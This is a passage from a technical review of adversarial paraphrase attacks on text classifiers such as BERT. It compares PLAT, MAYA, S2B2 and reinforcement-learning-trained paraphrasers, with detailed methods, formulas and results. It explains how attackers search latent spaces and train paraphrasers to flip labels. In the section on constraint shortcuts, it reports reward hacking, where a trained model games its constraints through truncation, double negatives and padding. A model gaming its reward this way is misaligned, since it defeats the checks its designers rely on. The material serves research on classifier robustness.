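PLAT and MAYA have nearly equal success rates, but PLAT's text is much more predictable and has far fewer new errors. The figures for MAYA are hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it reduced the number of errors. Lei and colleagues state that MAYA does not restrict its rewrites, yet Chen and colleagues describe rules for grammar and similarity. Those rules apply to paraphrased phrases but not to single-word swaps, which may explain some of the difference. Lost capital letters may explain more of it, since MAYA's example outputs contain "jupiter" and "clinton".

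In the human evaluation, volunteers looked at 100 successful attacks from each method on Yelp reviews, with the changes in bold. They judged that 77.1% of PLAT's attacks preserved the sentiment, compared with 53.5% of MAYA's and 49.8% of those from CLARE, a word-level attack. They also found PLAT's text more fluent than MAYA's in 45% of comparisons and less fluent in 26%. For sentiment, they had to decide whether any change reversed the sentiment of the part it replaced, even if the review as a whole remained clearly positive or negative. This strict test may partly explain why MAYA did so much worse here than in its own evaluation, where annotators labelled complete sentences.

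Lei and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation without the filter, so the filter's share of the improvement is unknown. Instead, they tested it indirectly by training classifiers on adversarial examples that kept the original labels. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it, which suggests that the filter removes some wrongly labelled examples, but not many.

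PLAT preserves the label better than the meaning. The volunteers found that fewer than 40% of the attacks from each of the three methods kept the original meaning, and PLAT's figure was 39.8%. PLAT often changes the meaning because BART never receives the phrase it is replacing and so cannot paraphrase it. In one review, "Excellent food" became "I had nothing but fun", which is equally positive but makes a different claim. In a sentence pair from MNLI, PLAT replaced the name Al Gore with "his predecessor Senator Al Gore", and added detail like this can change the correct label on that task.

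PLAT also depends on a very large candidate set. It succeeded on only 38.8% of the Yelp reviews with ten fillings per phrase, 92.2% with 100, and 98.4% with 5,000. The victim classifier must score every filling that passes the filter, so a single phrase can require thousands of queries. Lei and colleagues report that 100 adversarial reviews took 160 minutes on one graphics card. The filter also needs a good supply of labelled text.

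Phrase rewriting gets past a defence that stops many word swaps. Lei and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained to resist word-level attacks. The success rate of TextFooler, a synonym-substitution attack, fell from 94.5% on the ordinary model to 64.2% on this one. MAYA succeeded on 98.6% of the reviews and PLAT on 99.2%, though both had to change more of the text than on the ordinary model.

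## What classifier feedback adds: the S2B2 comparison

MAYA uses the victim classifier's scores to choose what to rewrite next, while SCPN and SynPG generate their paraphrases without feedback from the classifier. Moraffah and Liu built S2B2 (Score-based Sentence-level BlackBox Attack) to test how much a whole-sentence attack gains from using class probabilities, which online services such as Microsoft Azure return with their predictions. They compared it with SCPN, SynPG, a whole-sentence version of MAYA and an attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), all against the same classifiers.

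### Lists and spaces

Moraffah and Liu object that a set of paraphrases is a discrete list, so an attacker can use class probabilities to pick a sentence from it but not to steer the generator towards a new one. In a continuous space, where every sentence has coordinates, an attacker who sees the loss fall in one direction can keep moving that way.

They count the GAN-based attack among the discrete ones too, which does not fit its original design. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator G that turns a vector of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter I that turns a sentence into such a vector. For an original x and a classifier f, their attack looks for

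x* = G(z*), where z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ over all z with f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

Among the sentences that change the label, this is the one whose vector is closest to the original's. In practice, the attack samples 100 vectors within a small radius, submits the resulting sentences to the classifier, and widens the radius by 0.01 at a time until a label changes. The search uses only labels, but the space is continuous and has a defined distance.

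Zhao and colleagues used that distance to compare three classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. The average distance to a changed label was 0.12 for a classifier with 62% accuracy, 0.14 for one with 70%, and 0.26 for one with 89%. The better classifiers required larger changes, which preserved less of the meaning. For the most accurate one, "The man is walking his dog" became "A man is winning a race". In a pilot study of 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the rewrites similar to the original when the target was the middle classifier, and 58% when it was the most accurate.

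Zhao and colleagues suggested trying a variational autoencoder in place of the GAN. S2B2 does this and also guides its search by class probabilities instead of labels.

### Moving a sentence's code

In a variational autoencoder, the type of network that SUP also uses, the encoder turns a text x into a vector z, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into text. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

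The first term rewards the decoder for recovering the text. The second penalises the encoder when its codes stray from a standard normal distribution, p(z). The encoder adds random noise to each code during training, so the decoder learns to produce readable text from points near the code too. Moraffah and Liu use OPTIMUS, a large autoencoder with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder, and fine-tune it on the training texts of each dataset they attack, which an attacker would also need.

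S2B2 encodes the original once and then repeats four steps:

1. It draws 20 perturbations δ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
2. It adds each perturbation to the original's code and decodes the sums into 20 texts.
3. It submits the texts to the classifier and computes a loss for each.
4. It shifts μ towards the perturbations with low losses.

The last step uses natural evolution strategies, a method for improving a distribution when the attacker can evaluate the loss but not differentiate it. For p samples from a normal distribution, the usual estimate of the gradient and the resulting update are

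g = (1 / pσ²) Σ L′(x_i*) (δ_i − μ), and μ ← μ − ηg,

where x_i* is the text decoded from sample i, L′ is its loss and η is the learning rate, here 0.01. For example, take a single coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1. A perturbation of +0.5 gives a loss of 2, and one of −0.5 gives a loss of 1. Then g = (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, and μ moves to −0.0025, towards the better text. The next 20 perturbations come from around this new mean.

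With 50 rounds of 20 texts, the attack makes at most 1,000 queries per original. Moraffah and Liu compare this with earlier figures of 750 and 1,130 queries for TextFooler, the synonym-substitution attack, on film reviews. Their algorithm returns the final μ, from which an attacker can draw any number of texts. They do not state how many they drew for the evaluation or how they chose among them.

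They describe the perturbations as slight, but they set σ² to 1, the variance of the whole distribution p(z). If the codes of real texts followed p(z), a perturbed code would be about 71% as far from the original as the code of an unrelated text. Real codes may be more widely spread, which would make the noise relatively smaller. Either way, a nearby code does not guarantee the same meaning, because the autoencoder was trained to reproduce texts, without any paraphrase pairs.

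### The similarity penalty

Moraffah and Liu therefore add a penalty to the loss:

L′(x*) = max{0, log F_y(x*) − max log F_i(x*)} + λ(1 − R(x, x*)).

F_y is the probability of the correct label, and the second maximum is over all other labels i. R is BERTScore recall, which uses contextual embeddings to match each word of the original with the most similar word in the rewrite, then averages the similarities, giving rare words more weight. The number λ sets how much a loss of similarity counts.

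Suppose candidate A has a correct-label probability of 0.6 in a two-way classifier and a recall of 0.9, while candidate B has a probability of 0.45, which flips the label, and a recall of 0.6. With λ = 1, A has a loss of 0.41 + 0.10 = 0.51 and B has a loss of 0.40, so the search ranks B higher. With λ = 2, the losses are 0.61 and 0.80, so the search ranks A higher because it is closer to the original, even though it does not flip the label. Once every sample flips the label, the first term is zero and the loss depends only on closeness to the original.

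The penalty measures lost content better than added content because it starts from the words of the original. A rewrite that keeps all those words and adds a new claim receives only a small penalty.

Moraffah and Liu tested five values of the weight λ, from 0 to 2, against RoBERTa. As λ increased, the success rate fell and similarity to the original sentence rose. They settled on 0.5 and 1. For the evaluation they measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, so that S2B2 would not be judged on the same score it optimises. S2B2 is still the only attack in the comparison whose generator receives a signal about similarity.

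### Side-by-side results

The datasets are AG's News, which has four topics, and two collections of longer texts, IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. The table shows results against BERT. "Labels" and "scores" are the two versions of MAYA, both limited to rewriting whole sentences.

| Attack | AG's News: success | AG's News: similarity | IMDB: success | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: success | Yelp: similarity |
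|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2 | 81.2% | 0.72 | 62.2% | 0.65 | 66.9% | 0.71 |
| MAYA, scores | 75.2% | 0.56 | 54.7% | 0.46 | 52.8% | 0.48 |
| MAYA, labels | 71.3% | 0.54 | 49.8% | 0.46 | 48.9% | 0.48 |
| GAN-based | 70.2% | 0.62 | 44.6% | 0.51 | 38.6% | 0.48 |
| SCPN | 63.4% | 0.58 | 38.2% | 0.44 | 48.2% | 0.45 |
| SynPG | 66.8% | 0.51 | 35.1% | 0.39 | 45.1% | 0.39 |

S2B2 has the highest success rate and the highest similarity on all three datasets. Its success rates against the other two classifiers, RoBERTa and XLNet, are within about four points of these. All three classifiers date from 2018 and 2019, although the comparison appeared in 2024. Moraffah and Liu add that S2B2 does not work against generative models, such as GPT or T5, used as classifiers.

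SCPN and SynPG are close to each other in success, with SynPG ahead on the news and SCPN ahead on both kinds of review. SynPG has the lowest similarity on every dataset, which agrees with the crowd workers' ratings of its ordinary output. It also has the worst scores for grammar and fluency:

| Attack | IMDB: increase in errors | IMDB: perplexity | Yelp: increase in errors | Yelp: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
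| S2B2 | 1.45 | 98.6 | 1.67 | 109.8 |
| MAYA, scores | 1.90 | 116.4 | 2.17 | 162.1 |
| MAYA, labels | 1.83 | 121.9 | 2.29 | 171.3 |
| GAN-based | 2.98 | 136.9 | 3.22 | 175.2 |
| SCPN | 3.93 | 164.9 | 3.86 | 186.3 |
| SynPG | 4.61 | 238.2 | 4.91 | 264.8 |

Moraffah and Liu call the error figures an increase rate but give no unit, so 1.45 could mean 1.45% more errors or more than twice as many. The order of the attacks is the same either way. GPT-2 both generates S2B2's texts and computes their perplexity, which favours S2B2 regardless of how good its English is, because GPT-2 tends to assign high probability to the kind of text it generates. Further training on each dataset probably also lowered S2B2's perplexity by making its output more like the reviews it was rewriting.

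S2B2's 81.2% on AG's News is below the 93.1% that Chen and colleagues reported for full MAYA, which needed far fewer than 1,000 queries. The two figures come from separate experiments, and full MAYA has the easier task because it can change single words. But full MAYA is also a partial answer to the objection about lists, because it repeatedly rewrites its best candidate and so builds steps between sentences without a continuous space.

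### Can scores help an attack that only picks?

According to Moraffah and Liu, the score-based version of MAYA chooses from a set of paraphrases the one for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability. If the set is fixed, this rule cannot succeed more often than an attacker who sees only labels and submits every candidate, because that attacker will find any paraphrase in the set that flips the label.

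With two classes, as on IMDB, the two methods should succeed on the same originals, because the candidate with the lowest correct-label probability is a flip whenever any candidate is. With four classes, the score rule can miss a flip. For a news report, the rule would select a candidate with a probability of 0.40 for the correct topic and 0.20 for each of the others, which is not a flip, over a candidate with 0.45 for the correct topic and 0.50 for a wrong one, which is.

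Scores nevertheless raised MAYA's success on IMDB from 49.8% to 54.7%. The two versions must have differed in something besides the choice of candidate. The score-based version may have had more candidates, or it may have kept MAYA's loop and paraphrased its best paraphrase again. In the second case, class probabilities would have steered the generation of new sentences. Chance could also have contributed, since the generators' outputs can vary between runs and Moraffah and Liu do not report how many texts they attacked.

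### Separating the space from the search

Another experiment, again with BERT as the victim classifier, combined three search spaces with up to four ways of using the classifier's response. Rows marked "lowest probability" use the picking rule, and rows marked "none" use no search.

| Search space | Feedback | AG's News: success | AG's News: similarity | IMDB: success | IMDB: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
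| Autoencoder | scores, evolution strategies | 81.2% | 0.72 | 62.2% | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder | scores, lowest probability | 77.3% | 0.68 | 52.3% | 0.56 |
| Autoencoder | labels | 75.4% | 0.67 | 45.9% | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder | none | 69.1% | 0.66 | 40.1% | 0.50 |
| GAN | scores, lowest probability | 73.1% | 0.61 | 57.4% (?) | 0.50 |
| GAN | labels | 70.2% | 0.62 | 44.6% | 0.51 |
| GAN | none | 62.9% | 0.60 | 38.9% | 0.45 |
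| Paraphrases | scores, lowest probability | 75.2% | 0.56 | 54.7% | 0.46 |
| Paraphrases | labels | 68.1% | 0.59 | 42.9% | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases | none | 63.4% | 0.58 | 38.2% | 0.44 |

The entry with the question mark is a misprint in the original, "0.57.4", and probably means 57.4%.

If the table is taken at face value, most of the gain in success comes from feedback. On IMDB, using classifier scores raises the success rate in the paraphrase space from 38.2% to 54.7%, while replacing paraphrases with the autoencoder without feedback adds only two points. Under the lowest-probability rule, the autoencoder (52.3%) does slightly worse than paraphrases and apparently worse than the GAN, but its similarity is higher than that of paraphrases (0.56 against 0.46). On AG's News, under the same rule, it leads slightly in success and clearly in similarity.

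In the autoencoder space, evolution strategies beat the lowest-probability rule by 3.9 points on AG's News and 9.9 on IMDB. These are the best available estimates of what steering contributes, but Moraffah and Liu do not report how many queries the simpler rule used. If it used far fewer than 1,000, some of the gain comes from extra attempts.

The published settings make this a serious possibility because they allow only weak steering. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the expected movement of the mean in any one direction is at most 0.01 times the standard deviation of the loss per round. If that standard deviation is 2, the expected total over 50 rounds is at most 1, the same size as the random noise in that direction. A shift of 1 can still matter. If a flip needs a perturbation of at least 2 in the right direction, the shift raises the share of draws that flip from about 2% to 16%. But even at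 2%, 1,000 independent draws with no steering would almost certainly contain a flip. An unsteered search around the original code, using the same number of queries, would show how much the steering helps.

Evolution strategies could also search the GAN space, because they need only a decoder that turns vectors into text and a loss for each text, and Zhao and colleagues' generator is such a decoder. The table has no row for this combination because Moraffah and Liu regard it as impossible. Testing it would have shown whether S2B2's lead depends on the autoencoder or would hold in any continuous space.

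### Repeated figures in the ablation

Moraffah and Liu state that they removed the similarity penalty from every method to keep this experiment fair. But the figures in the S2B2 row are identical to those in the main comparison, where the attack included the penalty. Removing it should have changed the figures, since in their own test of λ, lowering the penalty's weight produced more flips and less similarity.

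The similarity scores suggest that the penalty was still applied in this row. On IMDB, similarity rises from 0.56 under the lowest-probability rule to 0.65 under evolution strategies, which is odd for a search that optimizes only for changing the label. If the row includes the penalty, the similarity gain comes at least partly from it, and the success rate without it would probably be higher than 62.2%.

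Moraffah and Liu state that they generated the paraphrases with MAYA's method, but the paraphrase row without feedback has the same figures as SCPN in the main comparison, and the lowest-probability row has the same figures as MAYA with scores. The rise from 38.2% to 54.7% on IMDB therefore seems to reflect a change of generator as well as a change of feedback. MAYA's two versions share a generator, and in the main comparison they differ by only 3.9 to 4.9 points across the three datasets.

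### How blind were the blind attacks?

Moraffah and Liu's Yelp results contradict their conclusion that attacks with label feedback outperform blind ones. The GAN-based attack, which they classify as decision-based, succeeded on 38.6% of the reviews against BERT, below SCPN's 48.2% and SynPG's 45.1%. It also came last against RoBERTa and XLNet. MAYA with label feedback beat SCPN by less than one percentage point against BERT.

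The S2B2 comparison ran SCPN and the GAN-based attack from the OpenAttack library with its ready-trained models, which explains much of this. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, list SCPN as blind and the GAN as decision-based, but they also counted both attacks' queries in a test on 1,000 film-review sentences. SCPN averaged 11 queries per sentence and succeeded on 68% of the sentences, while the GAN averaged 2 and succeeded on 41%.

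OpenAttack tags its SCPN code as requiring the victim's predicted labels, because the attack needs them to find a flip among its ten paraphrases. (The eleventh query is probably for the original.) This version of SCPN is therefore decision-based. If Moraffah and Liu ran it unchanged, their comparison contains no blind result for SCPN, and the supposed comparison between no feedback and label feedback is partly between two attacks that both use labels. For SynPG, they used Huang and Chang's released code, and they do not state how many paraphrases of each text they submitted.

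The version of the GAN-based attack in OpenAttack does much less than the original. Its default mode, trained on film-review sentences, makes one noisy reconstruction of the text, cuts it at the first full stop and submits the result without searching. One of the programmers noted beside the reconstruction step that something may be wrong there. A second mode, trained on short sentences from an inference dataset, does search. It tries ten vectors per round for up to six rounds, doubling the radius each time, but writes at most about ten words.

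Moraffah and Liu do not state which mode they used. Neither can rewrite a long restaurant review. Neither was trained on restaurant reviews or news, while S2B2's autoencoder was trained further on each dataset. The weak result on Yelp is therefore poor evidence about GANs and no evidence that labels are useless.

Length is a problem for SCPN too, because OpenAttack's version stops after 40 words or word fragments. That roughly covers an average AG's News item, but IMDB film reviews often run to hundreds of words. Moraffah and Liu do not mention splitting the reviews into sentences. If they submitted whole reviews, SCPN's candidates were at most a sentence or two long, and its similarity score of 0.44 on IMDB reflects missing text as well as bad paraphrasing.

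SCPN's results vary widely between studies, even on short texts. Moraffah and Liu report a 63.4% success rate for SCPN on AG's News, almost twice its rate in the StyleAdv experiments, which used the same dataset and type of classifier.

### Flips that nobody checked

Moraffah and Liu report no human evaluation. They measure S2B2's texts only with the similarity score, LanguageTool and perplexity, so the validity of its flips is unknown. S2B2 has the best similarity score in the comparison, so more of its flips are probably valid than SynPG's, for example, but the score doesn't show how many. Like the other attacks, S2B2 tends to select texts that have lost their meaning.

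The eight examples in the paper are encouraging. In one, a complaint about "the absolute worst service" becomes more formal but still calls the service the worst and advises readers to stay away. BERT labels it positive. Another review calls chicken wings overpriced and their quality bad. The rewrite softens "bad" to "mediocre" but keeps "tough and greasy", and most readers would still call it negative. A report that British riders had slipped to third place in a three-day event remains a sports report with almost the same words, but BERT classifies it as world news.

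These texts preserve names and details better than the amount of noise in the codes would suggest, but Moraffah and Liu chose them, so they are not a random sample. The news examples also show that the official label is sometimes doubtful even before the attack. AG's News labels a report on Bangkok's canals as science and technology, and BERT classifies the rewrite as business. A human judge might well reject both labels and choose world news. The success rate counts this as a flip, although the original label may have been wrong too.

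## Training the paraphraser against the classifier

S2B2 starts afresh with each text and carries over no information about the classifier from earlier attacks. An attacker can instead use the classifier's probabilities to retrain the paraphrase generator, so that it becomes more likely to produce paraphrases that flip the classifier's label for any sentence.

Researchers train a paraphraser against a classifier with reinforcement learning. The model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, used this technique to attack classifiers of film reviews and news. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, applied it to a pretrained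 paraphraser and published their full study in 2024.

### The reward and the KL penalty

Roth and colleagues start from Parrot, a paraphraser built on the language model T5. In each round of training, it writes one paraphrase x′ of every training sentence x. They then measure how far the paraphrase lowers the victim classifier's confidence in the correct label y:

V = P(y | x) − P(y | x′).

The reward is

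r = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V)),

where δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every constraint and 0 if it fails one. The constraints are the tests from the first section, on contradiction, similarity, acceptability, length (a difference of at most 30 characters) and added contrast phrases. A fluent flip with a similarity of 0.79, just short of the required 0.8, earns as little as gibberish.

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original, a paraphrase that lowers this to 0.85 gets a reward of 3.5, and one that lowers it below about 0.66 gets the maximum of 10. With two classes, the label flips only below 0.5, so the paraphraser can get the full reward without flipping the label. Flips became common anyway, perhaps because such classifiers seldom give intermediate probabilities.

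The paraphraser learns by minimising

L = −(r − b − βD) log π(x′ | x),

where π(x′ | x) is the probability it gives to the paraphrase. Training makes x′ more probable if the bracket is positive and less probable if it is negative. The baseline b is the average reward of 48 paraphrases of the same sentence at the last evaluation. If that average is 4 and we ignore D, a paraphrase with a reward of 10 becomes more probable, and one that fails a constraint becomes less probable, because its bracket is −4. But if every earlier paraphrase of the sentence earned zero, the baseline is zero too, and failing a constraint costs nothing.

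D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from ordinary paraphrasing. It is the average of log π(x′ | x) − log ρ(x′ | x) over the model's own outputs, where ρ is the paraphraser before training. Roth and colleagues divide both logarithms by the length of the paraphrase and set β to 0.4. If training typically doubles the probability of each word in these outputs, D is log 2, or 0.69, and the penalty βD is 0.28. If training multiplies the probability by a hundred, the penalty is only 1.8, while the reward can reach 10. The penalty therefore deters text that the old paraphraser would almost never write, but still lets the model strongly prefer particular phrases.

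### Success before and after training

Roth and colleagues trained attacks on two datasets of short texts. Rotten Tomatoes contains positive and negative extracts from film reviews. Financial PhraseBank contains sentences from financial news, labelled by whether an investor would find them positive, neutral or negative. Removing texts of more than 32 tokens (words or word fragments) left 359 film review extracts and 159 financial sentences for testing. The attacks targeted the classifiers DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, which are compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

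The attack generates 48 candidates for each test sentence. Its success depends heavily on the decoding method, the procedure that turns the model's word probabilities into sentences. Sampling draws each word at random from the more probable ones. Beam search extends partial sentences and keeps the 48 most probable at every step. Diverse beam search divides these 48 into groups and penalises a group for repeating the choices of the others. The low-diversity version has six groups and the high-diversity one has 48.

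The table gives success rates before training and after training at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes improbable words more common in the training paraphrases.

| Dataset and training | Beam search | Sampling | High-diversity beam search | Low-diversity beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, before training | 14.5% | 30.6% | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, trained at 0.85 | 85.5% | 41.8% | 66.0% | 43.2% |
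| Rotten Tomatoes, trained at 1.15 | 85.5% | 46.8% | 37.3% | 57.7% |
| Financial PhraseBank, before training | 11.3% | 20.8% | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| Financial PhraseBank, trained at 0.85 | 82.4% | 72.3% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Financial PhraseBank, trained at 1.15 | 88.1% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 79.9% |

Training turned beam search from the worst decoding method into the best. Before training, the 48 most probable paraphrases of a sentence are mostly near copies of it, which rarely flip a label. Training makes misleading paraphrases more probable, so beam search finds them. Beam search's rise from 14.5% to 85.5% therefore somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training. Compared with the untrained paraphraser using its best decoding method, the trained one raised the success rate from 30.6% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 21.4% to 88.1% on financial news.

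The paper's text gives lower figures for beam search (61.9% and 82.0%) than the table does, and does not explain the difference. The table shows the best of three runs with different random seeds, which Roth and colleagues chose by its validation results, and the runs varied considerably. The 82.0% can't come from one run on the test set, because 130 successes out of 159 make 81.8% and 131 make 82.4%. The lower figures could be averages over several runs, or they may be validation results, since both match whole numbers of validation sentences (227 of 367 and 137 of 167). The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right, but an attacker who trains only once should expect less than the table shows.

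### Many flips, few ideas

Roth and colleagues measured diversity by clustering the candidates' embeddings and counting the clusters. Low-diversity beam search produced the most clusters and sampling the fewest. Although sampling is random, training had concentrated the probabilities on a few words. For "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", sampling produced only four distinct paraphrases. All four say the company "has succeeded in" reducing, cutting or decreasing the jobs, and two differ only by a missing space.

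High-diversity beam search used more distinct word pairs than low-diversity beam search but produced fewer clusters, probably because many of its candidates were degenerate and clustered together. It also had the highest perplexity, while the other three methods were about equally fluent. Roth and colleagues prefer low-diversity beam search as a compromise between success, variety and fluency.

Beam search produces many successful candidates, although they can be repetitive. Of the 48 candidates, an average of 19.6 succeeded on Rotten Tomatoes and 27.6 on Financial PhraseBank. If these averages cover all originals, a candidate chosen at random succeeds about 41% of the time on the first dataset and 58% on the second. An attacker needs class probabilities to train the paraphraser, but could then succeed on many sentences with one attempt each, without seeing the classifier's output.

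### The cost in queries

Roth and colleagues compared their attack with nine word-level attacks under the same constraints. The strongest of the nine uses a language model to replace, insert and delete words.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Queries | Financial PhraseBank: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
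| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |

The trained paraphraser comes close to the strongest attack with a small fraction of its queries per sentence. However, the figure of 48 queries per sentence excludes training. Updating the baseline takes 48 paraphrases of every training sentence, and the film-review experiment had 2,972 training and 367 validation sentences. One round can therefore need about 160,000 queries, or fewer if the attacker discards paraphrases that fail a constraint before submitting them. The trained paraphraser uses 928 fewer queries per film review than the strongest word-level attack, so it makes up for the queries used in one round of training after about 180 reviews, and for twenty rounds after about 3,500. The experiment allowed up to 100 rounds. The method suits an attacker who wants to get a large amount of text past the same classifier.

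### Did the true label survive?

In the example about net sales, the classifier's label changed from negative to neutral when the attack replaced "decreased to" with "were limited to". Two of the six flips keep both sales figures intact. These flips are valid because a reader can still see that sales fell by about a sixth, which is negative for an investor, although "limited to" is awkward and no longer states the fall directly. The other four cut the earlier figure short, and a change to EUR 49.8 million "from EUR 59" is literally an enormous rise. Most readers would guess what is missing, but these four are poor evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

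In a second, less ambiguous example, the attack changed "the tendency is towards more developed packaging" to "the trend is towards more developed packaging", and the classifier's label went from neutral to positive. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the label change is clearly the classifier's error.

The sentence about ten jobs, which has a negative label, is more troublesome. One of the trained model's candidates is "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs." This doesn't contradict the original, but it adds a claim that an investor would welcome, so a positive label would probably be correct.

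The same problem appears in a third experiment, on TREC, a collection of questions that a classifier sorts by the kind of answer they need, such as a place or a number. Training raised the success rate against BERT from 42.2% to 95.8%, averaged over three runs. Roth and colleagues present "How does one find Rider College?" as a close rewrite of "Where does one find Rider College?", but the rewrite needs an explanation as its answer instead of a place. The original label no longer fits, so the flip is invalid, even though BERT's choice of "abbreviation" is wrong for both questions.

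Three annotators judged whether flips on Financial PhraseBank kept the sentiment of their originals. For each of 41 original sentences, they saw a small selection of flips chosen to represent the different clusters. By majority vote, 59% of the trained model's flips kept the label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-level attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Every flip had passed the automatic constraints, so the constraints let through many invalid ones.

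Multiplying success by validity gives a rough estimate of how many originals have a valid flip:

| Attack | Success rate | Validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained paraphraser, beam search | 88.1% | 59% | about 52% |
| Strongest word-level attack | 91.2% | 50% | about 46% |
| Untrained paraphraser, beam search | 11.3% | 100% | about 11% |

Training still looks worthwhile by this estimate, since it produces nearly five times as many valid results. Its lead over the word-level attack is much less certain. The annotators judged flips from a run with low-diversity beam search, not from the run that reached 88.1%. Using the 80% success rate of low-diversity beam search instead lowers the product to about 47%, level with the word-level attack. With only 41 originals, the 59% also has a sampling error of about 15 points either way. Roth and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people preferred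 their adversarial examples to those of word-level attacks, but a nine-point difference in a sample this small can't confirm that.

The untrained paraphraser's 100% validity was measured on only 18 original sentences, so its true validity could be as low as about 85%. Every method had found a flip for those 18. The trained model also handled 23 sentences that the untrained one could not flip. These probably needed larger changes, so the drop from 100% to 59% is not purely an effect of training. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they did not know which method had produced each sentence.

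As with SCPN, products of this kind tend to be too low. The correction is probably modest for the trained model, because if its flips of a sentence all contain the same added phrase, they tend to be valid or invalid together.

### Shortcuts through the constraints

As the first section explained, selection favours paraphrases that have lost the original meaning, and training repeats that selection thousands of times. Any kind of bad paraphrase that lowers the classifier's confidence and passes the tests becomes more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

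Roth and colleagues use a negative review, "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", to illustrate what their model did during training. The table shows some of the results and the weaknesses in the constraints that could allow such changes.

| Behaviour | Result | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | stops after "well-intentioned" | leaving out a criticism does not contradict it |
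| Contradiction | removes "fails to" | nearly all the words stay, so similarity can remain high |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | the words stay, and the inference model may misread the negation |
| Padding | adds a phone number twice | the addition fits within 30 characters and contradicts nothing |
| Rhetorical question | ends with "but why?" | the rule against contrast phrases does not cover it |

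Not every instance passed. The truncated review is 43 characters shorter than the original, so the length limit would reject it. But the limit allows cuts of up to 30 characters, so it would permit the removal of "fails to", which has eight. The contradiction test should catch that removal, though Roth and colleagues used small models for all three automatic judgements to save time and memory, and acknowledge that larger ones would do better.

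Prohibiting some phrases can lead the model to use others. The paraphraser learned to soften criticism by adding "however" or "nonetheless", so Roth and colleagues prohibited such phrases at the beginning and end of a sentence. For another negative review, nearly all the paper's printed candidates, generated by the trained model with beam search, end with "but there is something". This phrase isn't prohibited, and it hints at a redeeming quality without naming one. Roth and colleagues observe that the model learns phrases that shift the classifier's prediction on many sentences and inserts them wherever they fit.

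Maciąg (2024), in *Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers*, similarly found that other existing measures of meaning did not reliably detect negation and contradiction. With an unsuitable measure, the attack turned into style transfer. Against a sentiment classifier, for example, the paraphraser could learn to make negative reviews positive, which changes the correct label as well as the classifier's prediction.

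### TPRL and mutual implication

TPRL (Targeted Paraphrasing via RL) addresses the gap for omissions by testing implication in both directions. Aly Kassem and Sherif Saad present it in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, which describes it as the first use of reinforcement learning with a language model to generate natural adversarial attacks, although Roth and colleagues' short paper of 2022 came earlier. TPRL's measure of meaning is mutual implication,

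MI(x, x′) = [P(x implies x′) + P(x′ implies x)] / 2,

where a language-inference model estimates both probabilities. A truncated review follows from the full one, but the full review does not follow from the truncated one, so the score is around 0.5 instead of 1. Kassem and Saad chose this measure because embedding-based scores can rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as nearly equivalent.

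The reward gives equal weight to meaning and to the classifier's confusion:

r = 0.5 × (1 − P(y | x′)) + 0.5 × MI(x, x′).

Unlike Roth and colleagues' reward, this reward doesn't drop to zero when the meaning is lost. Suppose the classifier gives a sentence's correct label a probability of 0.95. An exact copy has an MI of 1 and earns 0.525. An unrelated sentence with an MI of 0 earns almost as much, 0.475, if it lowers the probability to 0.05. A good adversarial paraphrase that lowers the probability to 0.4 and has an MI of 0.9 earns 0.75. The good paraphrase earns the most, but the paraphraser still gets a substantial reward for achieving only one of the two aims. Maciąg proposes a weighted harmonic mean instead. With equal weights, the copy would earn about 0.10, the unrelated sentence nothing, and the good paraphrase 0.72.

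TPRL's generator is FLAN-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. Kassem and Saad first train it to paraphrase freely. They collect 560,550 paraphrase pairs from seven datasets and filter them much as Krishna and colleagues did for STRAP, which leaves about 96,000.

They then train the generator against a classifier with a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. Let q be the new probability of a chosen token divided by its old probability, and let A be its advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. PPO maximises the average of

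min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where the clip function keeps q within ε of 1. If ε were 0.2, making a successful token more than 20% more probable in one update would bring no further gain. The variant also removes improbable tokens from consideration, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands at every step. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 keeps the model near the original paraphraser. Before computing a reward, Kassem and Saad generate ten alternatives and keep the one that the Parrot tool rates as most adequate and fluent.

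### TPRL against SCPN and StyleAdv

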